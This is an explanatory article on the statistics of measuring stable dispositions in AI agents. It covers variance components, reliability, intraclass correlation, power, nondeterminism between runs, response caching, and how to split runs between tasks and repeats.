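# Reliability and statistical power in measuring stable dispositions of AI agents

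## What it takes to show that an AI agent has a stable disposition

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools to look things up, run programs or change files. Researchers who compare agents often describe them in words that people use for character, saying that one model is cautious or that another plans ahead. Such words ascribe a *disposition*, a tendency to behave in a certain way when the occasion arises. Some papers call this a "propensity". *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes propensity, what a system tends to do, from capability, what it can do.

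*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which Google's model Gemini 1.5 Pro had to stack five blocks into two towers of roughly equal height. The model did not know the heights, but it could measure any block as often as it liked, with a random error of about a tenth of the block's height on each reading. It measured each block once. Three readings fell between 9.65 and 10.29 centimetres, closer together than the typical error on a single reading, and the model wrote that it should probably measure again. It did not, and it built a poor pair of towers. An observer might conclude that Gemini 1.5 Pro is "not very goal-directed", using the paper's definition of goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal.

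### Four claims in one conclusion

In its weakest form, the conclusion is that the behaviour repeats, so the model would again measure too little on the same blocks task. A *run* is one attempt by one model at one task, from a fresh start. Runs differ because a model picks its words partly at random. The evidence that a behaviour repeats is *test-retest agreement*, which means that a second measurement gives the same scores as the first, or ranks the models in the same order.

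A broader claim is that the behaviour appears in other tasks, so that a model that skimps on measuring blocks also skimps on checking invoices. A *task* is a distinct situation in which the disposition can show itself. The evidence for this claim is *cross-task consistency*, which means that models that score high on one task also score high on others. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) found that most of the tested models kept their relative level of caution across navigation, triage and finance.

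The observer may also mean that the behaviour persists when the instructions are reworded and when a new version of the model is released. Consistency across tasks does not establish this, since the tasks may all share one style of prompt. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, describes an experiment by Oh and Demberg in which GPT models chose between options in moral dilemmas. Changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences.

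The strongest claim is that a single *latent trait*, an unobserved property of the model, causes its behaviour to correlate across tasks. For such claims, Lin adopts the condition that the trait must exist in the system and that changes in it must cause changes in the score.

Each claim can hold while the next one fails. In the invented table below, three models choose how often to check each item before acting, and each number is an average over many runs. In the last column, every check costs money that the model has been told to save, so a goal-directed model should check less. A dash marks a score that is irrelevant to the argument.

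| Pattern | Model | Blocks | Blocks, second round | Invoices | Blocks, reworded | Blocks, costly checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats only | A | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0 | – | – |
| | B | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.1 | – | – |
| | C | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | – | – |
| Repeats and appears in another task | A | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.9 | – |
| | B | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.0 | – |
| | C | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.1 | – |
| Also survives rewording | A | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
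| | B | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| | C | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

In the top pattern the ordering of the models holds on a second round of the blocks task and breaks on invoices, where model A checks most. In the middle pattern it carries over to invoices and breaks when the wording changes; a new version of each model could break it in the same way. In the bottom pattern nothing breaks it, and that is the trouble. Model C, supposedly the most goal-directed, should have cut its checks when they became costly, and it did not. A plain habit of making many tool calls accounts for every column. There may well be a common cause behind the scores, but it is not goal-directedness. (Three models are also far too few for a real study: two unrelated orderings of three agree by chance one time in six.)

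Something close to the bottom pattern appears in real data. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 language models questionnaires and choice tasks on personality and risk. The personality scales mix statements that point towards a trait ("I worry about things") with statements that point away from it ("I keep my cool"). If a respondent has trait θ and a habit b of answering towards one end of the scale whatever the statement, and the scale's midpoint is m, its average answer is θ + b on statements pointing towards the trait and 2m − θ + b on statements pointing away. The covariance of the two averages across respondents equals the variance of b minus the variance of θ, so their correlation is negative if the trait varies more across respondents than the habit does, and positive if it varies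 less.

The correlations for the five traits ranged from −0.69 to −0.82 among 20,993 people, but from +0.61 to +0.81 among the models. The answering habit accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, so the models' answers were consistent for a reason that had little to do with the traits. How far this applies to agents is less certain, because answering a questionnaire differs greatly from acting in a task, and the ten proprietary models, the most capable in the sample, showed less of the habit.

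### What a score is made of

To keep these claims apart, statisticians write each score as a sum:

X = mean + model + task + model-by-task + run error

Suppose that model A measured each block X = 1.0 times in one run. The *mean* is the average over all models and tasks, say 2.0. The *model* term is how far A departs from that average across tasks in general, say −0.5. The *task* term is how far the blocks task raises or lowers checking in every model, say +0.6. The *model-by-task* term is how much more or less A checks on blocks than the first three terms predict, say −0.8. The *run error* is chance variation in this one run, say −0.3. The parts add up to 1.0, but only the −0.5 reflects a general disposition.

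Every part except the mean varies, and the variance of each part is a *variance component*. When two models face the same task, the mean and the task term drop out of the difference between them:

X(A) − X(B) = difference in model terms + difference in model-by-task terms + difference in run errors

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reasoning to rankings of agents. A task that is hard for every model doesn't change the ranking, but an advantage that a model has only on certain tasks can. A large model-by-task component is enough to make behaviour repeat on the same tasks, but behaviour carries over to new tasks only if the model component itself is large.

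One run per model and task is not enough to separate the model-by-task term from the run error, because a single number contains both. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) adds terms to this sum for the *judge*, the person or model that scores the behaviour, and for this reason collected every judgment three times.

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, fitted the five-part sum to ten open-weight models, with words in place of tasks. Each model rated words from a vocabulary of over 100,000 on 14 scales, such as how concrete or exciting a word is, five times per word. On average, differences between words on which the models agreed accounted for 32.1% of the variance, and the model-by-word term accounted for 16.9%. Their labels can mislead readers familiar with the trait literature. They call the word term "Trait" and the model term "Bias", reasoning that a model that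 rates everything higher may merely favour one end of the scale, and they look for individuality in the model-by-word term.

For a claim such as "this model is cautious", the model component is still the relevant measure, since caution should show across tasks. But a large model component is necessary for a general trait and does not prove one, because bias could also produce it.

### Reliability and the intraclass correlation

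*Reliability* is the share of the variance in measured scores that reflects real differences between the things measured. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, gives the classical definition:

reliability = true-score variance / (true-score variance + error variance)

Which variance counts as "true" depends on the claim. Suppose, as an invented example, that the variance components are 1 for models, 2 for model-by-task interaction and 1 for run error. Two runs of each model on the same task share the model and model-by-task components, so their scores correlate across models at (1 + 2) / (1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75. Two runs on different tasks share only the model component, so the correlation falls to 1/4 = 0.25. A researcher could report either figure as the measure's reliability, but only the lower one bears on a general disposition.

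Such gaps are large in practice. Hardy and colleagues estimated reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99 for rankings of pairs of a model and its *harness* (the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions), but 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the models across harnesses. The scores measured success, but reliability is calculated the same way for dispositions.

Reliability also depends on how much the models differ. With the same error variance of 30, a true variance of 5 gives a reliability of 5/35 = 0.14, and a true variance of 200 gives 200/230 = 0.87. A task that produces a strong effect can therefore be poor at distinguishing individuals. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) explains this for laboratory tasks such as the Stroop test, in which people are slower to name the colour of the ink when the word spells a different colour. Nearly everyone shows this effect,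 but the less people differ in its size, the less reliably the test ranks them.

Similarly, in the blocks study, every model that Everitt and colleagues compared took fewer measurements when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. This is good evidence about language models in general, but a drop that all the models share, however large, does not show that one is less goal-directed than another.

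The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of total variance that lies between groups:

ICC = between-group variance / (between-group variance + within-group variance)

The meaning of an ICC depends on how runs are grouped. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) defines traits as tendencies that recur across tasks and distinguish one agent from another, and it groups runs by model. A high ICC then means that differences between models are large relative to differences between runs of the same model. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) groups runs by task, within one agent at a time. It put questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tool use, to agents 64 times each. On the hardest questions, GPT-4o with web search had an ICC of 0.304, so about 30% of the variance in success was between questions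 and 70% was between repeated attempts at the same question. This ICC helps in deciding how often to repeat a question, but it carries no information about models' traits because it is calculated from a single model.

Two hypothetical cases show that the intraclass correlation (ICC) by task does not measure whether models differ in disposition. In the first, two models attempt the same ten tasks, and both always check their work in the same five and never in the other five. The ICC is 1 with tasks as the groups, because behaviour depends entirely on the task, and 0 with models as the groups, because the models behave identically. In the second, one model checks its work about three times in every task and the other about once, with a little variation between runs. The ICC by task within either model is 0, even though the two models clearly differ in disposition.

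Even when runs are grouped by model, a high ICC supports only the claim that behaviour repeats on that task if all the runs come from one task, because the model-by-task term then counts as a difference between models. Zhao and colleagues therefore test cross-task consistency separately. With measurements from two occasions, researchers must also choose between an ICC for consistency and one for absolute agreement. If every model's score rises by the same amount, consistency stays high but agreement falls. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, treat a gap between the two as a sign of such a systematic shift.

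### False positives, false negatives and power

A study can report a trait that doesn't exist (a *false positive*) or miss one that does (a *false negative*). By convention, researchers accept a false-positive rate of 5%, which means they call a correlation significant if one at least as strong would arise less than 5% of the time when the true correlation is zero. *Statistical power* is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if it exists, so the false-negative rate is one minus the power.

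A study can have good reliability and still lack statistical power. With eight models, ten thousand runs can remove almost all the run error from each model's average, but the sample size is still eight. Analysing those runs as if they were independent is what Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, calls pseudoreplication, and it makes statistical significance too easy to find.

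Suppose a researcher scores eight unrelated models on two tasks and finds a correlation of 0.4. The P value is about 0.33, far from significant, but the 95% confidence interval, by the usual approximation, runs from −0.42 to 0.86, so the result is compatible with both no correlation and a strong one. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of this size would reach significance only about one time in four. The P value is calculated by assuming that the true correlation is zero, so it cannot be read as a 33% chance that the correlation is zero. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* lists this among the common misreadings.

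Finding no significant correlation is therefore not the same as finding no trait. According to *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a non-significant result can mean that there is no effect, that there is a real effect the study had too little power to detect, or that the effect is ambiguous. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* reports that, in ten psychology journals over three sample years, about 81% of the articles that discussed a non-significant effect may have taken it to show that there was no effect.

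Supporting a claim that an effect is absent requires a different procedure. *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) recommends the *equivalence test*, which checks whether an effect is smaller than a size fixed in advance. Suppose researchers treat any correlation between −0.3 and 0.3 as too weak to matter. At the 5% level, the test succeeds only if the 90% confidence interval lies inside that range. With eight models, even an observed correlation of zero has an interval from −0.63 to 0.63, so the test cannot succeed whatever correlation is observed.

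## How much behaviour varies between identical runs

Run error is the only part of a score that a researcher can measure with one model and one task, by repeating the task with the same prompt, tools and settings. It starts with how a language model produces text.

### How temperature enters the choice of a token

A model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For every token i in its vocabulary the model computes a score z(i), and software turns the scores into probabilities:

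p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

The sum runs over all tokens j. T is the *sampling temperature*, the setting that controls how random the choice is. The software draws the next token at random with these probabilities. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. At T = 1 the first has a probability of 73%. At T = 0.5 this rises to 88%, and at T = 2 it falls to 62%. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so at that setting the software takes the highest-scoring token every time.

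### Why runs differ even at temperature 0

Even without the random draw, the same prompt often gives different text. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the cause to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when added to so large a number, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model's scores come from very long sums, and the number of requests the server processes together affects the order of addition. The same request can therefore receive slightly different scores depending on how busy the service is.

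Small numerical differences between runs can change an answer when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two answers to one question that diverge at such a point. In one answer, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while in the other "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Yuan, Li and colleagues also ran a small reasoning model at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Its accuracy on problems from a 2024 mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the twelve. With 32-bit arithmetic, which keeps more digits than the usual 16-bit kind, the standard deviation was zero.

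Model output at temperature 0 can be deterministic on a private server. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested twelve combinations of model, prompt and seed setting on their own server, sending 20 identical requests for each, one at a time. Each combination gave 20 identical replies. When they sent other traffic at the same time, four of the twelve gave more than one distinct reply.

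Engineers can also keep the order of the additions constant. According to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different completions before this change and one after it. The change slows the main matrix calculations by about 20%, and *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that results still differ between types of chip. Researchers who use a commercial service usually cannot control any of this.

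### How a small difference grows

Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so once two runs differ by one word, the probabilities of later tokens differ slightly too. In an agent, the difference can also change an action, which then changes what the agent sees next.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, describe one such case at temperature 0. The model Qwen3-32B had to change how Django, a web framework, steps through pages of results. Two runs were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched one file whose location it had assumed, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and succeeded.

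Early splits like this are typical. For one of the models in that study, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at temperature 1.0 and 56 at temperature 0, so lowering the temperature delayed the split but didn't prevent it. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared repeated runs of office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting, and found that 60% of first divergences came in the first two steps.

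### Ten attempts at the same 500 tasks

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much these differences change a benchmark score. They used the 500 software problems in SWE-Bench Verified, where automated tests determine whether the agent has succeeded. They tested each of three models in two harnesses, at temperature 0 and at the temperature that the model's developers suggest. They ran each of these twelve configurations on all 500 problems ten times, producing 60,000 trajectories (complete records of an attempt).

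Benchmark scores often come from one pass through the tasks. Here, the best and worst of the ten passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. The standard deviations, in points, were as follows:

| Model | Harness | Suggested temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 1.0 |
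| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 1.5 | 1.7 |

Temperature 0 never reduced the variation. It is less clear whether it increased the variation, because a standard deviation estimated from ten passes is imprecise. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. For one model, DeepSWE-preview in the nano-agent harness, the average share of tasks solved was lower at temperature 0 (20.4%) than at temperature 1.0 (31.4%).

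An agent's total score can stay steady across identical runs while its results on individual tasks vary a lot. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once and only 15.5% every time, so its results differed between attempts on more than a third of the tasks.

Stronger models have the same problem. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each five times per task on GAIA and a set of customer-service tasks. Consistency of success remained low throughout, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

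### The standard error of a rate

Suppose a behaviour either occurs in a run or does not, and occurs with probability p. The rate that a researcher observes in n independent runs has a standard error of

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.96 standard errors on either side. With 30 runs of one task and a rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.25 / 30) = 0.091, which gives plus or minus 18 points. An agent that checked its work in 15 of 30 runs might really do so 32% of the time or 68% of the time.

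The same formula predicts how much a benchmark score should vary between passes. If a model had a 24% chance of solving each of 500 tasks, the standard deviation would be √(0.24 × 0.76 / 500), or 1.9 points. Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym averaged 23.9% at its suggested temperature, but its standard deviation was 1.4 points.

The observed value is lower because tasks differ in difficulty. A task that the model always solves, or never solves, adds nothing to the variation between passes. The correct variance uses each task's own success rate p(i) and the number of tasks N:

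variance of one pass = average of p(i)(1 − p(i)) / N

The average of p(i)(1 − p(i)) equals p(1 − p), where p is the overall success rate, minus the variance of the success rates across tasks. For a given overall rate, the total therefore varies less between runs when success rates differ more across tasks. For example, if a model solves 22 of the 500 tasks every time, 196 half the time and 282 never, it solves 120 on average, or 24%. Only the 196 uncertain tasks contribute to the variance of the total, which is 196 × 0.25 = 49, so the standard deviation is 7 tasks, or 1.4 percentage points. Many other combinations of success rates would give the same standard deviation.

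In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks four times in each of two sessions. Over the eight attempts at each task, it failed 83 tasks every time and solved 10 every time. For the 512 attempts in one session, the formula that assumes equally difficult tasks gives a standard error of 1.75 percentage points, while using only the variation within tasks gives 1.01. The two sessions differed by six solved attempts, which is about the difference expected from the smaller standard error.

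Results on short question-answering tasks can vary even less. In *MemCode* (2026), six runs of a 1,540-question test at temperature 0 all scored about 78%, within 0.84 percentage points of one another. If every question had had an independent 78% chance of being answered correctly on each run, the scores would typically have spread over about 2.7 points.

Unequal difficulty lowers the noise only if the attempts are independent. When a search tool fails for an hour, or a provider updates a model partway through the runs, many attempts go wrong together and the formulas underestimate the error. *Benchmarks as Random Variables* (Buran and Čadek) reports that repeated evaluations often vary more than binomial sampling predicts, especially with agents. The formulas therefore give a first estimate, and a second session on another day is a useful check on it.

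### What repetition can achieve

More runs always reduce run error. How much this improves the final estimate depends on what else is uncertain. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, had 16 models solve 99 recent programming problems, with two prompts and five runs each, 15,840 scored runs in all. If the 99 problems stand for a larger population of similar problems, the variance of a model's score is

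(B + W / R) / N

where B is the variance of success rates between problems, W is the average of p(i)(1 − p(i)) within problems, R is the number of runs per problem and N is the number of problems. Repetition shrinks only W / R. For the median model, even unlimited runs would have narrowed the confidence interval by just 14%, and for the model with the most to gain by 23%. The rest of the error can fall only with more tasks.

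Repeating the runs helped little because about 80% of the problems gave the same result in all five runs. The temperature was also low, at 0.3 for most models. Zhou and colleagues caution that repetition could help more at higher temperatures or with more problems of medium difficulty. They also studied only single replies, and agents that take many steps may vary more.

If a researcher wants to know only how a model does on those 99 problems, B drops out of the formula, and enough runs can remove nearly all the error. Treating the 495 runs per prompt as one large independent sample gives the wrong margin of error in both cases. In this study, it made the interval about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set.

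Researchers can also use repeated runs to estimate the run error itself. Mustahsan and colleagues ran 64 trials per question and checked how many they needed for their ICCs by task to stabilise. On the two easier levels of GAIA, 8 to 16 trials were enough, but the hardest level required about 32. On that level, the ICC for GPT-4o with web search fell from 0.428 with two trials to 0.341 with eight and 0.313 with 32. On 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents, the ICC ranged from 0.496 to 0.735 across eight models.

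Those trial counts are probably higher than necessary. The paper estimates the variance between tasks from the variance of the task averages, but with few trials each average still contains run error, and this inflates the ICC. For GPT-5 on the hardest level, the final ICC of 0.629 implies that the formula would give 0.686 with two trials, exactly the figure in the paper. The same calculation comes within about 0.01 in four of the other five series. (It predicts too large a drop for GPT-4o on the hardest level.)

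Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by subtracting W / R from the variance of the task averages. With this correction, two or three runs on half of their problems predicted the ICC on the other half with an average error of 0.09 to 0.11. Using all five runs reduced the error only to 0.08. A short pilot can therefore be enough to plan a study if it includes many tasks.

### From success to dispositions

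The studies by Bjarnason, Mustahsan, Zhou and their colleagues measure success, not dispositions such as caution or planning. A standard deviation of 1.5 points on SWE-Bench Verified therefore can't be used to estimate how consistently a model asks for permission before it deletes a file. The amount of variation has to be measured separately for each behaviour. The mechanism behind the variation is the same, however, because an agent's cautious and careless actions result from token choices, just as its correct and incorrect ones do. The standard error can also be calculated in the same way for any behaviour that can be scored as present or absent.

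An agent's actions can vary a great deal between runs while its success stays constant. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave two small models 50 clinical tasks, such as ordering a test or recording a blood pressure, and ran each task five times. At temperature 0.7, Llama-3.1-8B placed at least one order in 43 tasks, and its orders differed between runs in all 43. In 26 tasks it ordered something on some runs and nothing on others. Yet the benchmark marked all five runs as failures in 22 of the 43 tasks. A study of whether this model tends to act or hold back would have found large run error where the success score showed none.

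Agents' choice of tools tends to vary less. Yagubyan ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks at temperature 1.0. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity between two runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools used and 0.69 for the details passed to those tools, such as search terms and dates. Final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues also found that agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. A disposition defined by which tools an agent uses may therefore take fewer runs to measure than one defined by when it uses them.

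The measure of variation should not depend on the number of runs. If an agent asks for permission 90% of the time, the chance that its runs do not all match is 41% with five runs and 65% with ten. Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend the share of pairs of runs that disagree. If p is the probability that the agent asks, the expected share is 2p(1 − p), or 18% in this example, for any number of runs.

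### Choosing the temperature and the number of runs

Studies should test an agent at the temperature people will use, since a claim about its disposition is normally a claim about that use. Setting the temperature to 0 may leave the noise in place and can change the behaviour, as it did for DeepSWE-preview. Two models at the same temperature aren't necessarily equally random, because the formula divides each model's own scores by the temperature, and those scores may be more spread out in one model than in the other. Many reasoning models have no temperature setting, and for these Rabanser and colleagues kept the provider's defaults. A study that makes a claim across temperatures has to test several and report each separately.

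The researcher next pilots every task with two or three runs. For each task, the researcher takes the observed rate p̂ and calculates p̂(1 − p̂) × R / (R − 1), where the last factor corrects for the small number of runs R. The average over tasks estimates W. Suppose an agent attempts 20 tasks three times each, and six tasks give mixed results, with the behaviour appearing in one or two of the three runs. Each mixed task contributes 2/9 × 3/2 = 0.33 and the others contribute nothing, so the estimate of W is 0.10.

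The researcher then decides how precise the average over those N tasks must be. For a margin of error m,

runs per task = 1.96² × W / (N × m²)

With 20 tasks and a margin of 5 points, this gives 7.7, so eight runs per task. In the worst case, with every task at 50%, W is 0.25 and the answer is 20. A pilot this small can easily underestimate W, which is a reason to choose a number between the two. For a single task at a rate of 50%, a margin of 10 points takes about 96 runs and a margin of 5 points about 384. (A behaviour that never appears needs separate treatment, because the formula then gives a standard error of zero.)

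Comparing two models takes more runs than measuring one, because both scores contain error. For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of passes per model is about 15.7 × SD² / d², where SD is the standard deviation of one pass and d is the difference to detect. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with their median standard deviation of 1.5 points and 500 tasks per pass, detecting a 2-point difference takes nine passes per agent (4,500 attempts) and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36 (18,000 attempts). On a single task, telling a rate of 50% from one of 70% takes about 90 runs of each model. With 30 runs each, the chance of detecting that difference is only a little over one in three.

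The noise in some scores, such as an average over several kinds of task, has no simple formula. Researchers can estimate it by collecting a large pool of runs and drawing smaller samples from it. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) ran an agent 50 times on each of 54 task variants and drew 10,000 subsamples of each size. With six runs per variant, 95% of the scores fell between 30.65 and 38.51, a range too wide to separate two agents that differ by 2 or 3 points. The method understates the noise as the sample size approaches the pool size, because all samples of 50 runs contain the same runs.

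In the main study, runs of different models should alternate. Otherwise, a slow server or a change at the provider may affect one model more than another and look like a difference in disposition.

### Cached answers that look like perfect consistency

All of these calculations assume that every repeat is a fresh run. When Anand first repeated judgments to measure their noise, 99.8% of the repeats were byte-for-byte copies of earlier replies. The requests went through a gateway, software that passes them on to the model providers, and the gateway was storing replies and returning them again. As a result, the variance component for run error came out as zero, and the judges appeared perfectly consistent.

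The replies in that study were scores from judges, but a gateway can also cache an agent's replies. If an agent checks its work half the time, 30 runs that reuse one cached reply will show it checking either 30 times or never. The standard error would then be zero, although the study contains only one real run. A fixed random seed can have the same effect, since it may repeat a single draw.

The most reliable way to detect cached responses is to log the identifier that the provider attaches to each response. A cached copy keeps the identifier of the original, which is how Anand found the fault. Cached responses also tend to arrive much faster than new ones.

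Comparing the texts of repeated replies can help detect caching if the replies are long. At temperature 1.0, Yagubyan found fewer than 5% of final replies identical, so many exact matches would be suspicious. Short replies are weaker evidence because they can match without a cache. With no cache involved, Bellibatlu and colleagues asked two models 20 times each to read one number from a medical note, and got one distinct reply from one model and three from the other. Their open-ended questions produced between 14 and 20 distinct replies out of 20. Before the main study, a researcher can therefore test for caching by sending one open-ended question 20 times, at a temperature well above 0 and without a fixed seed. If the replies are all the same, the researcher should turn off response caching and discard the repeats collected so far. Adding a random string to each prompt would also bypass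 the cache, but the runs would no longer be identical.

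## How many tasks are needed, and why more runs cannot replace them

A researcher who wants to rank models by caution, and can run each model 120 times, has to divide those runs between tasks and repeats. Each model could attempt 120 different tasks once, or repeat a handful of tasks enough times to average out nearly all the run error. The variance components for models, model-by-task interaction and run error determine how reliable each design is.

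### The reliability of an average

Suppose every model attempts the same N tasks, R times each, and its score is the average of all N × R runs. What differs between models is then the model term, the average of N model-by-task terms and the average of N × R run errors. An average of n independent quantities has 1/n of the variance of a single one. So if M is the variance of the model terms, I that of the model-by-task terms and E that of the run errors, the variance of the scores across models is M + I/N + E/(N × R). Only M reflects a general disposition, which gives

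reliability = M / (M + I/N + E/(N × R))

The number of runs per task, R, appears only in the last term. More runs shrink that term towards zero, so reliability approaches but cannot exceed M / (M + I/N). Repeating a task gives a better estimate of how a model behaves on that task, but this estimate includes whatever is peculiar to that model on that task, which can only be averaged out by adding other tasks.

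Take M = 1, I = 2 and E = 6, so that a single run is mostly noise. Three ways of spending 120 runs per model compare as follows:

| Tasks | Runs per task | I/N | E/(N × R) | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 6 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.87 |
| 120 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.94 |

Run error contributes the same 0.05 each time because the total number of runs is the same, so the whole difference comes from the interaction term. With four tasks, even unlimited runs give a reliability of only 0.67. A researcher could reach the same reliability with just 16 runs, each on a different task.

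Repeating the study on the same four tasks would not reveal the problem. The model-by-task terms would be the same both times, so the two sets of scores would correlate at (1 + 0.5) / 1.55 = 0.97.

One run per task is the best use of a fixed number of runs, but tasks cost money too. Someone has to write each one, build its environment and check that it works. If a new task costs as much as c runs of every model in the study, the most efficient number of runs per task is

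R = √(c × E / I)

With the same variances and c = 12, this is √36, or six runs. A budget worth 360 runs of every model then covers 20 tasks with six runs each, for a reliability of 0.87. The same budget would cover 27 tasks with one run each, for a reliability of 0.77, or eight tasks with 30 runs each, for 0.78. The researcher also needs some repeat runs to separate I from E.

### Working from correlations

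Many studies report how strongly tasks correlate across models and give no variance components. The correlation between two tasks is r = M / (M + I + E/R), and putting this into the formula for reliability gives the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910 for mental tests:

reliability = N × r / (1 + (N − 1) × r)

Here r is the mean correlation over all pairs of tasks. At r = 0.3, four tasks give a reliability of 1.2 / 1.9 = 0.63. Nine tasks give 0.79, so ten are needed to reach 0.8, a common minimum for research use.

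| Mean correlation between tasks | Reliability of four tasks | Tasks needed for 0.8 | Tasks needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 36 | 81 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 16 | 36 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 4 | 9 |

Extra runs raise r because they reduce the noise in each task's score. In the example with variances 1, 2 and 6, r is 0.11 with one run per task and 0.31 with 30, but it can never exceed 1/3. A low correlation between two tasks is therefore evidence of a large interaction if each task has many runs, but it may be mostly due to noise if each has only one.

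The formula assumes that scores vary by about the same amount on each task, and that new tasks will correlate with the old ones as strongly as the old ones correlate with each other. The second assumption fails easily. A researcher who starts with three similar coding tasks may find r = 0.5, calculate that four tasks are enough, and then add a negotiation task that correlates with none of them.

### Tasks as a sample from a wider set

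The formula treats the tasks in a study as a random sample from all the tasks in which the disposition could appear. In 1973 Herbert Clark pointed out that researchers who tested people on a list of words generalised their results to new people and, without justification, to new words. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, extend the point to faces, therapists and anything else that researchers sample. They call a factor *random* if the researcher wants to generalise beyond the examples in the study, and *fixed* if those examples are all that matter.

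Mistakenly treating tasks as fixed produces false positives. Suppose two models have the same general level of caution, and a researcher compares them on four tasks with 30 runs each, again with I = 2 and E = 6. If the researcher allows only for run error, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.05) = 0.32. But the difference varies from one set of four tasks to another with a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.55) = 1.05. A test at the 5% level will then declare the models different about 55% of the time. The models do behave differently on those four tasks, so the researcher's mistake is to say that one is more cautious in general. Forster and Dickinson's *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* found similarly high error rates in simulations of language experiments, where false positives could reach at least ten times the intended rate in extreme cases.

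The simplest remedy is to calculate one difference between the two models for each task and test those differences, so that the sample size is the number of tasks. For more than two models, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) recommends a mixed model, a regression that estimates a separate average for each language model and treats questions as random. In its comparison of six models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, using a mixed model changed which claims about the ranking were supported. Not all studies of agents treat tasks as random. Yagubyan used simpler tests and acknowledged that treating tasks as random would have been more appropriate.

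Having few tasks also limits power. In a standard experiment with people, power approaches 1 as the number of participants grows. Judd and colleagues show that this stops being true when the materials are also a sample. They consider a study in which every participant responds to faces from two groups, and the true difference between the groups is half a standard deviation. If differences between individual faces account for 30% of the variance and the study has eight faces, power levels off at about 0.2, however many people take part. With 32 faces, it levels off at about 0.7. A study of agents with eight tasks and thousands of runs has much the same limit on its power.

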